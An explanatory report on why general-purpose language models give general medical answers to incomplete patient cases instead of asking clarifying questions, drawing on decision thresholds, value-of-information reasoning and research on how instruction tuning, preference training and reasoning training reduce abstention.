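# Safety and reliability of general-purpose language models as clinical assistants when the case is incomplete

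## What is a general answer to an incomplete case?

A general-purpose language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Its maker sells it for many uses and has not designed it for a specific medical purpose or had it approved for one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Members of the public, doctors and nurses ask them very large numbers of medical questions. These questions often leave out details such as an age, a date, or a daily pill the patient has taken for so long that it no longer seems worth mentioning. The model cannot examine the patient, so unless it asks for more information or has access to the patient's records, it has to answer from what the person typed.

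The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* describes a 30-year-old woman who reports abdominal pain and asks what to do. Her case illustrates the kind of opening that researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, gave to 21 models in 2025. A reply that suits most women who might send this message would mention indigestion, constipation, period pain or a stomach bug. It would suggest rest, fluids and an over-the-counter painkiller, with a visit to the doctor if the pain gets worse or lasts more than a day or two. This advice is decent for most of these women but dangerous for a few, and nothing in the message shows which group she is in.

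She could supply the facts that would settle it in a sentence or two:

| Missing fact | A reply that changes the advice | What the advice becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Her period is late | The pregnancy may lie outside the womb (an ectopic pregnancy), where it can rupture and bleed. She needs a test and an assessment the same day, and an ambulance if she feels faint. |
| Site of the pain | It began around the navel and moved to the lower right | This is the usual course of appendicitis. She should go to hospital today. |
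| Onset | Severe pain on one side, within minutes | A twisted ovary can lose its blood supply in hours. She should go to an emergency department now. |
| Fever | 38.5 °C, with pain low in the pelvis | An infection or an inflamed appendix becomes more likely. A doctor should see her the same day. |
| Medicines | Ibuprofen every day for a bad back | An ulcer becomes more likely, and more of the same painkiller could make it bleed. |

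Her message is an *incomplete case*, a description of a patient that lacks facts which could change the right advice. Every description leaves out some facts, but some of them, such as her eye color, don't affect the advice. If she had written that she was seven weeks pregnant, in severe pain and had just fainted, much would still be unknown, but none of it would change the advice to call an ambulance.

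The reply about rest and fluids is a *general answer*, meaning advice that fits the typical person with such a complaint and does not depend on the missing facts. Many real replies are not purely general, because they end with a list of warning signs. A line such as "if you could be pregnant, get seen today" makes the advice depend on the missing fact. This is much better than no warning, but the patient has to decide whether it applies to her. A woman whose periods are always irregular may overlook it, whereas a direct question about the date of her last period would have shown that she might be pregnant.

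### How a clinician would handle the same case

A clinician who met this woman would first take a history, asking when and where the pain started, whether it has moved, when she last had a period and what medicines she takes. The clinician would then press on her abdomen, take her temperature, pulse and blood pressure, and order tests, almost certainly a urine pregnancy test and perhaps blood tests and an ultrasound scan. Throughout, the clinician keeps a *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far, and narrows it only as evidence comes in. A negative pregnancy test would very nearly rule out ectopic pregnancy but would not rule out appendicitis.

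The Philadelphia Inquirer describes this work as narrowing the field to the most likely cause. That is right as far as it goes, but it passes over a habit that matters a great deal when facts are missing. Clinicians also check for the dangerous causes, likely or not. Few young women with abdominal pain have an ectopic pregnancy, and doctors order the test anyway, since it costs little and a missed case can kill. (How improbable a cause must be before anyone may set it aside depends on the harm of missing it as well as on the odds.)

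Doctors call the corresponding mistake *premature closure*, which means settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough evidence. People made this mistake long before chatbots existed. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), a report on how people use ChatGPT for health, describes a woman in Indonesia who suddenly lost vision and whose family blamed fatigue. Her daughter in San Francisco entered the symptoms, the earlier advice and some background into ChatGPT, which warned of a possible stroke and dangerously high blood pressure. The mother measured her blood pressure, the reading supported the warning, and she went to hospital. OpenAI chose this story for its own report, so it doesn't show how often such cases go well. It does show the right sequence, in which someone reopens a question the family had closed and the patient then gets the missing fact.

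The Mass General Brigham researchers found the opposite when they tested models on 29 vignettes, short written patient cases of the kind medical students learn from. They concluded that the models "collapse prematurely into single answers" where clinicians keep several possibilities open. The same models did well later in each case, when more of the findings were available.

Someone at home often needs to know the *disposition*, or advised level of care, more urgently than the name of the disease. Dispositions range from staying at home to calling an ambulance. A nurse on a telephone line can send the woman to hospital without knowing whether the trouble is her appendix or her ovary. *Under-triage* means advising a less urgent level of care than the patient needs. The general answer above under-triages every woman in the right-hand column of the table except perhaps the one with the bad back,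 whom it harms by recommending the painkiller. Advising too urgent a level wastes money and time and crowds emergency departments, so an assistant cannot solve the problem by sending everybody to hospital.

### What a language model is

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Developers adjust its settings using an enormous body of text until it predicts well what comes next in a passage. It predicts one token, roughly a word or part of a word, adds it to the text and repeats. The training text includes medical journals, the public pages of teaching hospitals and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, social media and question-and-answer forums. After this training alone, a model only continues text. Given the woman's message, it might well produce a message from another forum user with a stomach ache.

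Developers therefore train the model further. In *instruction tuning*, they give it example requests paired with good replies and adjust it until it tends to do what a user asks. In *preference training*, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or automated judges rate alternative replies, and the model is trained to produce the kind that rates higher. Its behavior then depends heavily on what the judges prefer, including whether they rate a clarifying question as highly as an answer that looks complete.

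OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example replies, and that the company turns their comments into rubrics, or scoring lists, for measuring its models. Among other things, the physicians look for replies that miss important context or sound too certain. This feedback can make a model better at medicine and conversation, but it cannot supply missing facts about a particular patient, such as when she last had a period.

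### Missing facts, missing knowledge and invented facts

A model can give bad medical advice for different reasons, and public discussion tends to conflate them. In the woman's case, the model may have every textbook fact about ectopic pregnancy and still go wrong because it lacks information about her.

A chatbot can also answer wrongly because its medical knowledge is missing or false, which is a different problem from an incomplete case. Nicholas Tiller, a researcher at the Lundquist Institute in California, put 250 questions to five chatbots in February 2025 and judged only a little over half of the replies correct, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One question was whether 5G causes cancer. The answer is the same whoever asks, so a chatbot that gets it wrong would not do better by questioning the user. The problem is similar with "bixonimania", an eye disorder that researchers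 made up in 2024 and planted online in fake papers. Chatbots absorbed the falsehood and were soon mentioning the disorder to users who described sore eyes.

Invented facts are falsehoods that originate in the model, which researchers usually call hallucinations. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* cites a January 2026 report by the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI that lists chatbots inventing body parts among the hazards. The difference between invented and missing facts is smaller than it looks. A model that writes "since you are not pregnant" to a woman who never mentioned pregnancy has invented a fact, and a general answer rests on the same assumption without stating it.

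These problems should be kept apart because they need different remedies. Better training text can fill gaps in knowledge, and checking replies against reliable sources can catch inventions, but neither will supply a fact that only the patient has. OpenAI tracks the problems separately. In June 2026 it reported that the share of health replies with a flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. That figure has little bearing on general answers, since every sentence in a general answer can be true. The same announcement included a more relevant comparison. A panel of physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, failed to seek needed context less often than older models did, and less often than physicians who wrote replies to the same conversations. *Managing generative-AI health information resilience* (Awad, El-Naggar and colleagues, 2026) similarly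 argues, on conceptual grounds and without data of its own, that guidance can be factually correct in general and still unsafe for the person who receives it.

Actual failures are not always so easy to classify. Science News describes two volunteers in a University of Oxford study who acted out the same case, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o, a model current in late 2024, about a headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in bright light. One added that the headache had "suddenly developed" and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o correctly advised immediate medical attention. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient.

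Lack of medical knowledge is a poor explanation for the different answers. The Oxford team found that the models they tested could name the condition about 95% of the time when the researchers entered the written scenario themselves, and GPT-4o could plainly connect a sudden, extreme headache with an emergency. The second volunteer did not mention how quickly the headache came on, and GPT-4o did not ask. But that omission is not a full explanation, because headache with a stiff neck and aversion to light is also the classic picture of meningitis, which was enough reason to send the person to hospital. Adam Mahdi, who leads the Oxford group, says that nobody knows why such a small change of wording had so large an effect.

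### Who uses these systems, and how much

OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, both launched health products in January 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 January, presented a separate space in ChatGPT where people could connect their health data. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic's launch followed four days later. Despite the similar names, the products differ. Claude for Healthcare is mainly for hospitals, insurers and health companies, although Anthropic also began to let paying subscribers in the US connect their own lab results and records. Anthropic advertises, among other uses, sorting the messages patients send to a clinic to find those that need attention at once, and patients' messages will have the same gaps as the woman's.

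Medical records connected to ChatGPT can fill some of the gaps. Since July, when OpenAI opened the feature to adult users across the US, ChatGPT has been able to consider a person's medicines and test results anywhere in a conversation, with their permission. OpenAI warns in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that these records may be incomplete or out of date, for instance by still listing a medicine the patient has stopped taking. Records also seldom show recent symptoms, such as where the pain was an hour ago. The company's executives maintain that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

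OpenAI reported in January that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million regular users, and one in four of them asked about healthcare in any given week. By July, OpenAI put that weekly number above 300 million. The daily figure is widely cited, but not always accurately. Science News gives it as 40 million questions, and Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* gives it as 40 million Americans.

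The January report also puts seven in ten health conversations outside clinic hours, when there may be no one else to ask. But OpenAI defines clinic hours as 8am to 5pm, so more than six in ten would fall outside them even if conversations were spread evenly around the clock.

Independent figures for the US also show heavy use. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 adult volunteers had in the year to June 2026. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of the conversations, more than any other subject, and 49% of the volunteers had at least one conversation that dealt with it. OpenAI's own figure, a little over 5%, does not conflict with this because it is a share of messages worldwide. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 34% of US adults ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. Salud America!'s *Chatbot Diagnosis*,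 which draws on the same survey, reports that a quarter use them to diagnose symptoms. KFF (2026), a health policy organization, asked about monthly use and got 29%, up from 17% two years earlier.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians had brought at least one use of AI into their practice. Most of this use was paperwork and reading, with 39% using AI to summarize research and standards of care. Another use was help with diagnosis, at 17%, up from 12% in 2024. The often-repeated claim that 81% of US physicians use AI at work comes from the same survey, but its chart labels that figure "any awareness or use", and it includes 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offers. The survey covered all kinds of AI, so general-purpose models account for an unknown part of these numbers. OpenAI says that millions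 of clinicians worldwide use ChatGPT each week, some of them for advice on patients' care. Optometry Times (2026) reported this in April, when the company made a version for clinicians free to verified US professionals.

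## When is the most likely answer the wrong advice?

The most likely diagnosis does not always lead to the best advice. Most headaches are harmless and pass on their own or with minor treatment, according to *Emergency MRI in acute dizziness and headache*. Anyone who knows only that a person has a headache will therefore nearly always be right to guess a harmless cause, but that guess is not enough to decide whether the person should stay at home.

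NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, generally recommends urgent referral once a patient's symptoms carry a 3% chance of cancer, and it uses a lower threshold for children. For a patient at the 3% threshold, the most likely explanation is something other than cancer, but the right advice is still to have the tests.

### The threshold for sending someone to hospital

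Suppose an assistant can advise a patient either to go to hospital or to stay at home, and let p be the probability that the patient's symptoms have a dangerous cause. Sending the patient to hospital when the cause is not dangerous results in a loss L_false, the burden of a needless visit. Keeping the patient at home when the cause is dangerous results in a loss L_miss, the harm that prompt care would have prevented. Correct advice results in no loss.

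On average, then, sending the patient costs (1 − p) × L_false and keeping the patient at home costs p × L_miss. Hospital is the better advice when the second figure is larger, which happens when

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If a miss and a needless visit were equally bad, the threshold would be 50% and the best advice would follow the more likely possibility. The worse a miss is compared with a needless visit, the lower the threshold.

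The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this reasoning to medicine in 1975 to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis was uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Substituting L_miss for B and L_false for H gives the formula above. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* extends the idea to other decisions, including the one at issue here, referral to a higher level of care.

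A 3% threshold makes sense under the same formula if a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as a needless referral. NICE did not use the formula to choose 3%. Its guideline group wanted a threshold below 5% to improve diagnosis, and settled on 3% after considering the expense and clinical downsides of referring more people.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Among people who report a headache and nothing else, 1% have a dangerous cause. A needless hospital visit does 1 unit of harm, and missing a dangerous cause does 200. Sending a person to hospital therefore does less expected harm than keeping them at home when the chance of a dangerous cause is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. The 1% chance is high enough to justify hospital, even though 99 of every 100 people sent there would have been fine at home.

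The assistant could instead ask one question, such as whether the pain reached its worst within a minute. Suppose 95% of people with a dangerous cause would answer yes (the question's *sensitivity*) and 90% of people without one would answer no (its *specificity*). Among 10,000 people, 100 have a dangerous cause, and the three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Needless visits | Missed emergencies | Average loss per person |
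|---|---|---|---|
| Send no one | 0 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Send everyone | 9,900 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Ask, and send those who answer yes | 990 | 5 | 0.20 |

An answer of yes raises the probability of a dangerous cause from 1% to 8.8%, well above the threshold, and an answer of no lowers it to 0.06%, well below. The yes and no groups should therefore get opposite advice, and the assistant cannot tell them apart until it asks.

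The *value of a question* is the expected loss of the best advice available now minus the expected loss of the best advice once the question is answered. Here it is 0.99 − 0.20, or about 0.79 of a needless visit per person. This is the value of information in decision theory, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). The 2026 paper applies it to language models by having the model ask a question only if its value exceeds a penalty for asking.

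A common alternative is to let a model ask only when its confidence drops below a set level. Dong and colleagues object that such a rule ignores the stakes. In the headache example, a model could rightly be 99% sure that the cause is harmless, which would be above almost any threshold, yet asking the question would remove four-fifths of the expected loss. Their own medical test has a related weakness, because it awarded the same ten points for identifying any of 15 diseases, so a missed emergency counted no more than a missed minor illness. Braithwaite and Scotch (2013), in *Using value of information to guide evaluation of decision supports*, had already argued against judging diagnostic aids by whether they name the right disease. For a 64-year-old man with severe chest pain, they would have the aid start with causes such as a heart attack or a clot in the lung, where speed changes the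 outcome, and leave panic attacks and sore rib cartilage for later.

### How much depends on the numbers

People will disagree about whether a miss is 200 times as bad as a needless visit. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to set such thresholds, which depend on how ill the patient is and what clinicians and patients value. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that clinicians have not widely adopted the original model, because its thresholds looked implausibly far from what doctors do. They propose adding a term to the model for the patient's values. In *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, Allenbrand (2026) recommends varying the disputed losses and reporting where the best decision changes.

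In the headache example, if a miss were only 50 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold would rise to about 2%, and the best advice without asking a question would change from going to hospital to staying home. The question would still be worth asking. If asking has no drawbacks, it reduces the expected loss whenever a miss is between about 10 and 1,800 times as bad as a needless visit. So two people who disagree about whether to send the patient to hospital can still agree that the assistant should ask first.

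A more serious weakness of the example is that it assumes a very accurate question, and few real questions separate patients so well. *Updates on aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage* describes the Ottawa rule for bleeding around the brain, under which doctors investigate a sudden severe headache if the patient has any of six features. A person could report five of them in a chat: age 40 or older, neck pain or stiffness, a witnessed blackout, onset during exertion, and pain that peaked instantly. The sixth requires an examination. Among 2,131 patients whose headaches had peaked within an hour, the rule caught every bleed but cleared only 15.3% of the patients without one. With that accuracy, the loss in the example would fall only from 0.99 to about 0.84. *Emergency MRI in acute dizziness and headache* describes the accuracy of the wider set of warning features that doctors look for in headache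 as unclear.

### When a question is not worth asking

A question has no value if every possible answer leads to the same advice. Allenbrand, of Quest Diagnostics, proves this for diagnostic tests, and the proof also applies to questions. A volume from National Academies Press describes an exercise test that would put the probability of disease at 98% if abnormal and 76% if normal. If doctors would treat at either probability, the result cannot affect the decision, however accurate the test is.

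A question is therefore useful only over a middle range of probabilities of a dangerous cause. Pauker and Kassirer worked out the two ends of that range in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below a "testing" threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above a "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing. For the invented headache question, the range runs from about 0.05% to 8.3%. Above 8.3%, a dangerous cause would still be likely enough after a "no" that the person would need to go to hospital. Böttcher and Felder show in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (2025) that the range narrows as a test becomes more costly or harmful. If the burden of asking were a twentieth of that of a needless visit, the range would run from about 0.08% to 7.8%.

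The value of a hypothetical perfect question limits how many questions are worth asking. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) applies this principle to document searches, which should end once even perfect information would be worth less than the effort of getting it. For the headache, a perfect question would be worth 0.99 at the start but only about 0.11 after a no to the first question, so the effort of a long questionnaire would soon outweigh what it could save.

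Delay matters most for patients who are already likely to be in danger. Suppose that waiting for a reply makes things worse by 2 units for anyone with a dangerous cause. If the chance of a dangerous cause is 1%, waiting adds an average of 0.02 units of harm, far less than the 0.79 the question saves. If the chance is 50%, waiting adds 1 unit and the question saves nothing, because even an answer of "no" would leave the probability at about 5%, ten times the threshold. The scoring guide of *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health assistants, reflects both situations. An assistant gets a poor mark if it offers suggestions before asking about the patient's situation, but graders may not penalize missing questions when the patient has clear emergency symptoms, such as signs of a stroke.

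An assistant can also reduce the harm from delay by giving a warning and asking a question in the same message. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots' advice on what level of care to seek, includes a vague message about dizziness. The expected reply asks for the missing information and adds brief safety precautions. If the user then mentions weakness on one side, the advice becomes an emergency referral, whereas brief advice on self-care might be enough if the user had only skipped a meal and recovered quickly.

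A model may still fail to weigh downsides sensibly when left to itself. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that seven open-weight models kept consulting an expert even when doing so was certain to lower their score.

### When the missing facts cannot change the decision

For some decisions, one can check whether the missing facts matter without estimating probabilities. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) does this for clinical scores, which assign points to findings and recommend action once the total reaches a threshold θ. When some items are missing, let S_min be the total if each missing item scored as low as possible, and S_max the total if each scored as high as possible. The case is *determinable* if S_min ≥ θ or S_max < θ, because every possible total then falls on the same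 side of the threshold. It is undeterminable if S_min < θ ≤ S_max.

The main example is CHADS2, a score for the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older each add one point, and a previous stroke or mini-stroke adds two. A score of 2 or more means high risk.

- A patient is 80 and has a history of heart failure. Nothing is known about blood pressure, diabetes or previous strokes. The total is at least 2 whatever those facts turn out to be, so the patient is at high risk and the case is determinable.
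- A patient has high blood pressure but neither heart failure nor diabetes. Age and stroke history are missing. The total could be anything from 1 to 4, so the case is undeterminable.

The second description contains three of the relevant facts and the first only two, but only the first supports a decision. An assistant that judged whether it had enough information by the number of facts it was given would get both cases wrong. A case is undeterminable if even one possible value of a missing fact would change the decision, however unlikely that value is. Models often fail to check for this. In the group's earlier *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), the models' most common error was to fill in plausible values for the missing facts.

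If a case is determinable, questions about the missing items have no value for that decision. But a question may also not be worth asking when a case is undeterminable only because of some very remote possibility. The definition is therefore of limited use for open-ended complaints. A message can establish that someone needs an ambulance, as it did for the pregnant woman who had fainted, but hardly any message about a headache or stomach pain can establish that the person is safe at home, because some combination of missing facts would always make the symptom dangerous. An assistant that insisted on strict determinability before reassuring anyone would never stop asking questions. To advise someone to stay at home, it also needs to consider probabilities and losses.

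### Right for most patients and harmful for a few

Treatment advice raises the same problem. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant how to treat a new clot in a leg vein and does not mention that the patient is bleeding from an ulcer. Anticoagulants, which stop blood from clotting, are right for nearly everyone with such a clot. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that rational patients will always choose them for at least the first three months, "barring obvious contraindications such as overt bleeding". A contraindication is a fact about a patient that makes a normally good treatment harmful.

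In another invented example, 98 of 100 patients with clots would each gain 10 from the drug, and the 2 who are bleeding would each lose 100. Recommending the drug to all 100 is right 98% of the time and produces an average gain of 7.8, compared with zero for recommending it to no one. Someone who looked only at the average or the success rate would see nothing wrong. Asking about bleeding first, and withholding the drug from the 2 who are bleeding, raises the average by only 2, to 9.8, but that increase comes entirely from sparing each of them a loss of 100.

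Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that nobody can know what a drug will do for an individual, so every decision about a drug has to rest on data from groups. A doctor who has asked about bleeding still relies on an average, taken over patients who are not bleeding. The general answer goes wrong because it averages together patients who differ in a fact that reverses the advice, when one question would have revealed that fact.

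### The case for general advice with warning signs

Defenders of general answers can reply that doctors often give them too. A family doctor who sees a feverish child with no obvious cause will often recommend fluids and rest and tell the parents when to come back. British doctors call this *safety-netting*. In *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care*, such advice must include a plan for what might happen, usually in the form "if x happens then do y". Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues (2022) write in *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up* that safety-netting has become best practice when a diagnosis is uncertain, although doctors vary widely in how they do it.

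Doctors' warnings are also often brief. *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* analyzed recorded phone calls and found that doctors mentioned about two things to look out for each time they gave such advice. In 12 of 36 warnings about symptoms persisting, doctors did not say how long to wait. A chatbot's list of warning signs can easily be more complete.

The threshold model supports this defense up to a point. A warning such as "go to hospital now if the pain came on suddenly" lets patients answer the question for themselves. If they do this as accurately as they would have answered the assistant, the expected loss in the headache example is still 0.20, and nobody has to wait for another message. But if only 70% of the people in danger realized that the warning applied to them, and the number of needless visits stayed the same, the loss would rise to about 0.70. Below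 roughly 55%, sending everyone to hospital would have a lower expected loss than giving the warning.

Research on emergency department discharge suggests that patients may not remember or understand advice about when to return. *Patient-Reported Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* cites a review in which only 47% of patients correctly recalled what staff had told them, and another study in which 79% had gaps in their understanding of when to return. In its own survey, no more than 8% of patients reported poor understanding, but people may not know what they have misunderstood. Forgetting is less of a problem with a chatbot because its advice stays on the screen, but recognizing that a warning applies may be just as hard. The Oxford volunteer who wrote only of a "terrible headache" would have had to connect a word like "sudden" in a warning with the case.

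Doctors normally give these warnings after taking a history, and often after an examination or a test, so the warnings cover what nobody can yet know. Under NICE's *Suspected cancer* guideline, for example, if a woman's blood test for ovarian cancer is below the threshold and her doctor finds no other cause for her symptoms, the doctor should tell her to return if they become more frequent or persistent. When a chatbot gives the same kind of warning in its first reply, the warning often covers facts the patient could have supplied at once.

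General advice with warning signs is therefore adequate when the crucial fact has yet to emerge, the patient will be able to recognize it and get help in time, and the interim advice is safe for everyone who might receive it. An ordinary cold in a healthy adult usually meets these conditions, but a sudden headache does not, because the crucial fact is already available and waiting for a clearer sign can be fatal. When doctors miss a bleed from a leaking aneurysm and it bleeds again, 70% of the patients die, according to *A Web-based Decision Tool to Estimate Subarachnoid Hemorrhage Risk* (Manella, Sivasankar and colleagues, 2018). The anticoagulant case fails the last condition, because the advice itself harms a patient who is already bleeding.

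## Why do instruction-tuned models answer instead of asking?

GPT-4o did not ask the Oxford volunteer how quickly the headache had come on, although it could connect a sudden headache with an emergency. The usual explanation for such omissions is that developers train and grade models on complete answers. The evidence for this explanation is much stronger for some stages of training than for others.

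### Pretraining

In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text. Each passage adds a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that passage, so the model minimizes its loss by matching the patterns and frequencies of its training text. This loss does not favor answers over questions. The likely next line is a question if the text so far resembles a transcript from a nurse's telephone line, but a line about indigestion if it resembles a health website's page on stomach pain.

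Pretraining favors filling gaps with something plausible. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model which fits its training text well will produce falsehoods even if everything in that text is true. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

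The date of a patient's last period is an extreme case of such a fact, since it appears nowhere in the training text. The proof concerns facts about the world, so applying it to patients is an inference, but something similar should happen. Most women who complain of stomach pain are not pregnant, so a continuation that assumes the woman is not pregnant is more probable than one that assumes she is.

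These errors are avoidable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a developer could build a system that answers a fixed set of questions and replies "I don't know" to everything else. How readily a model declines to answer therefore depends heavily on what the developer does after pretraining.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning continues the same kind of training on pairs of requests and good replies. If nearly every request contains all the necessary facts, and nearly every reply is a complete answer, the model gets almost no examples of replies that ask for missing facts.

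*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how this stage affects *abstention*, which means declining to give a decision on the evidence available. The test has more than 35,000 questions that no one could answer as written. In one example, a dog's owner states the prescribed dose of a steroid per kilogram and asks how much to give, but leaves out the dog's weight. The researchers scored abstention leniently, counting any reply that asked for the missing fact, expressed uncertainty or pointed out a false assumption.

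To separate the stages of training, the researchers used Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage, and compared each copy with the pretrained Llama model that Tülu was built on. Abstention mostly rose during instruction tuning and preference training, for instance on questions with a false premise, but on questions that lacked a necessary detail, it fell sharply during instruction tuning. The researchers report consistent results for a larger Tülu model and for Meta's pretrained and tuned versions of Llama 3.1.

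This comparison between copies of one model is good evidence of where the drop occurs, but weaker evidence of its cause. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few requests with missing details, but they inferred this from the makeup of public datasets and did not retrain a model to check.

An experiment on three small models gives the suggestion some support. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) started with models that had only been pretrained. Versions tuned on direct answers alone never asked a question, while those tuned on a mixture of direct answers and clarifying questions asked in 12%, 40% and 43% of cases, depending on the model, before any preference training. The requests were short factual questions, some of them ambiguous, so the result may not carry over to medical complaints.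 It does show that training examples can affect whether a model asks questions, even without a change in how judges score replies.

### Preference training

The judges in preference training typically compare possible next replies without seeing how the conversation would have continued.

Suppose ten women send the same message about stomach pain, and one of them is pregnant. One candidate reply gives each woman a page of sensible general advice, and the other asks when her last period was. A judge who sees only these replies will probably prefer the first, because the second contains no advice. If the judge also saw the next exchange, they would see that asking the question led to advice that suits all ten women, while the general advice suits only nine.

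Zhang and colleagues speculate that this practice explains why models presuppose one meaning of an ambiguous request. They tested an alternative in which a simulated user answers the model's question, the model replies again, and the judgment depends on whether the final answer is the one that user needed. The table gives their F1 scores for models that always asked a question first. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the final answers match those the different users expected.

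| Model | No preference training | Judged on the question alone | Judged on the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma (7B) | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Judging only the question a model asked did little for two of the three models, while judging the final answer helped all three. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a ready-made scoring model trained on general conversations judged the questions, while the final answers were judged using known correct answers to this same kind of problem. Every model in the table always asked a question, so the experiment tests which question to ask but not whether to ask one.

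In another experiment, the models could either ask a question or answer directly. Training them on judgments of the final answer raised the share of cases in which they asked from 12–43% to 56–61%. The experiment didn't include models trained on judgments of the first reply alone, so it shows that judging the final answer can increase asking, but not that judging only the first reply suppresses it. The extra questions were also poorly targeted. The trained Llama 2 model's choices of when to ask agreed with human judgments of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

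The Tülu results are also evidence against preference training being the main cause, since abstention on questions with missing details had already fallen sharply before that stage began. Ordinary judging plausibly discourages questions, but this is still largely an inference.

Looking one exchange ahead would not be enough for medicine in any case, because Zhang and colleagues' method ignores how serious each error is. It counts how many users each reply satisfies and settles ties in favor of answering directly. If the follow-up advice went wrong for just one of the ten women, asking would tie with the general answer at nine each and lose, even if the general answer missed an ectopic pregnancy and the follow-up only gave poor advice about constipation.

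### Reasoning training

Many recent models go through a further training stage that teaches them to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often use problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and coding. Only a correct final answer earns a reward, and the problems contain all the information needed to solve them, so this training does not reward a model for asking for more.

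When Tülu's developers added a stage of this kind, abstention fell. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models from early 2025, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were more accurate on questions that had an answer, but their abstention was 24% lower on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects they were trained on most. Letting s1.1 reason for longer further improved its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

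Both of those reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning that other models wrote, so only the Tülu result tests the reward directly. Because it compares the same model before and after that training stage, this is one of the better-supported parts of the explanation. The researchers hypothesize that a clear-cut reward for correct answers crowds out the handling of uncertainty.

The models' reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final reply. In other cases, the models invented the missing detail and calculated from it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. Part of the problem is therefore how models respond after detecting signs that something is missing.

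### Tests that reward guessing

Developers compare their models on public tests, and the scoring can influence which models developers prefer. Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs c points. Guessing earns an average of p − c(1 − p), which is better than abstaining only when

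p > c / (1 + c)

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 200 | 99.5% |

(The paper by Kalai and colleagues pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models can each answer 60 correctly without guessing, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a 10% chance of being right. One model guesses on all 40 and gets, on average, 64 questions right and 36 wrong. The other replies "I don't know" to those 40 and gets 60 right and none wrong. The guessing model scores higher, 64 to 60, if wrong answers score zero, but lower, 28 to 60, if each wrong answer loses a point.

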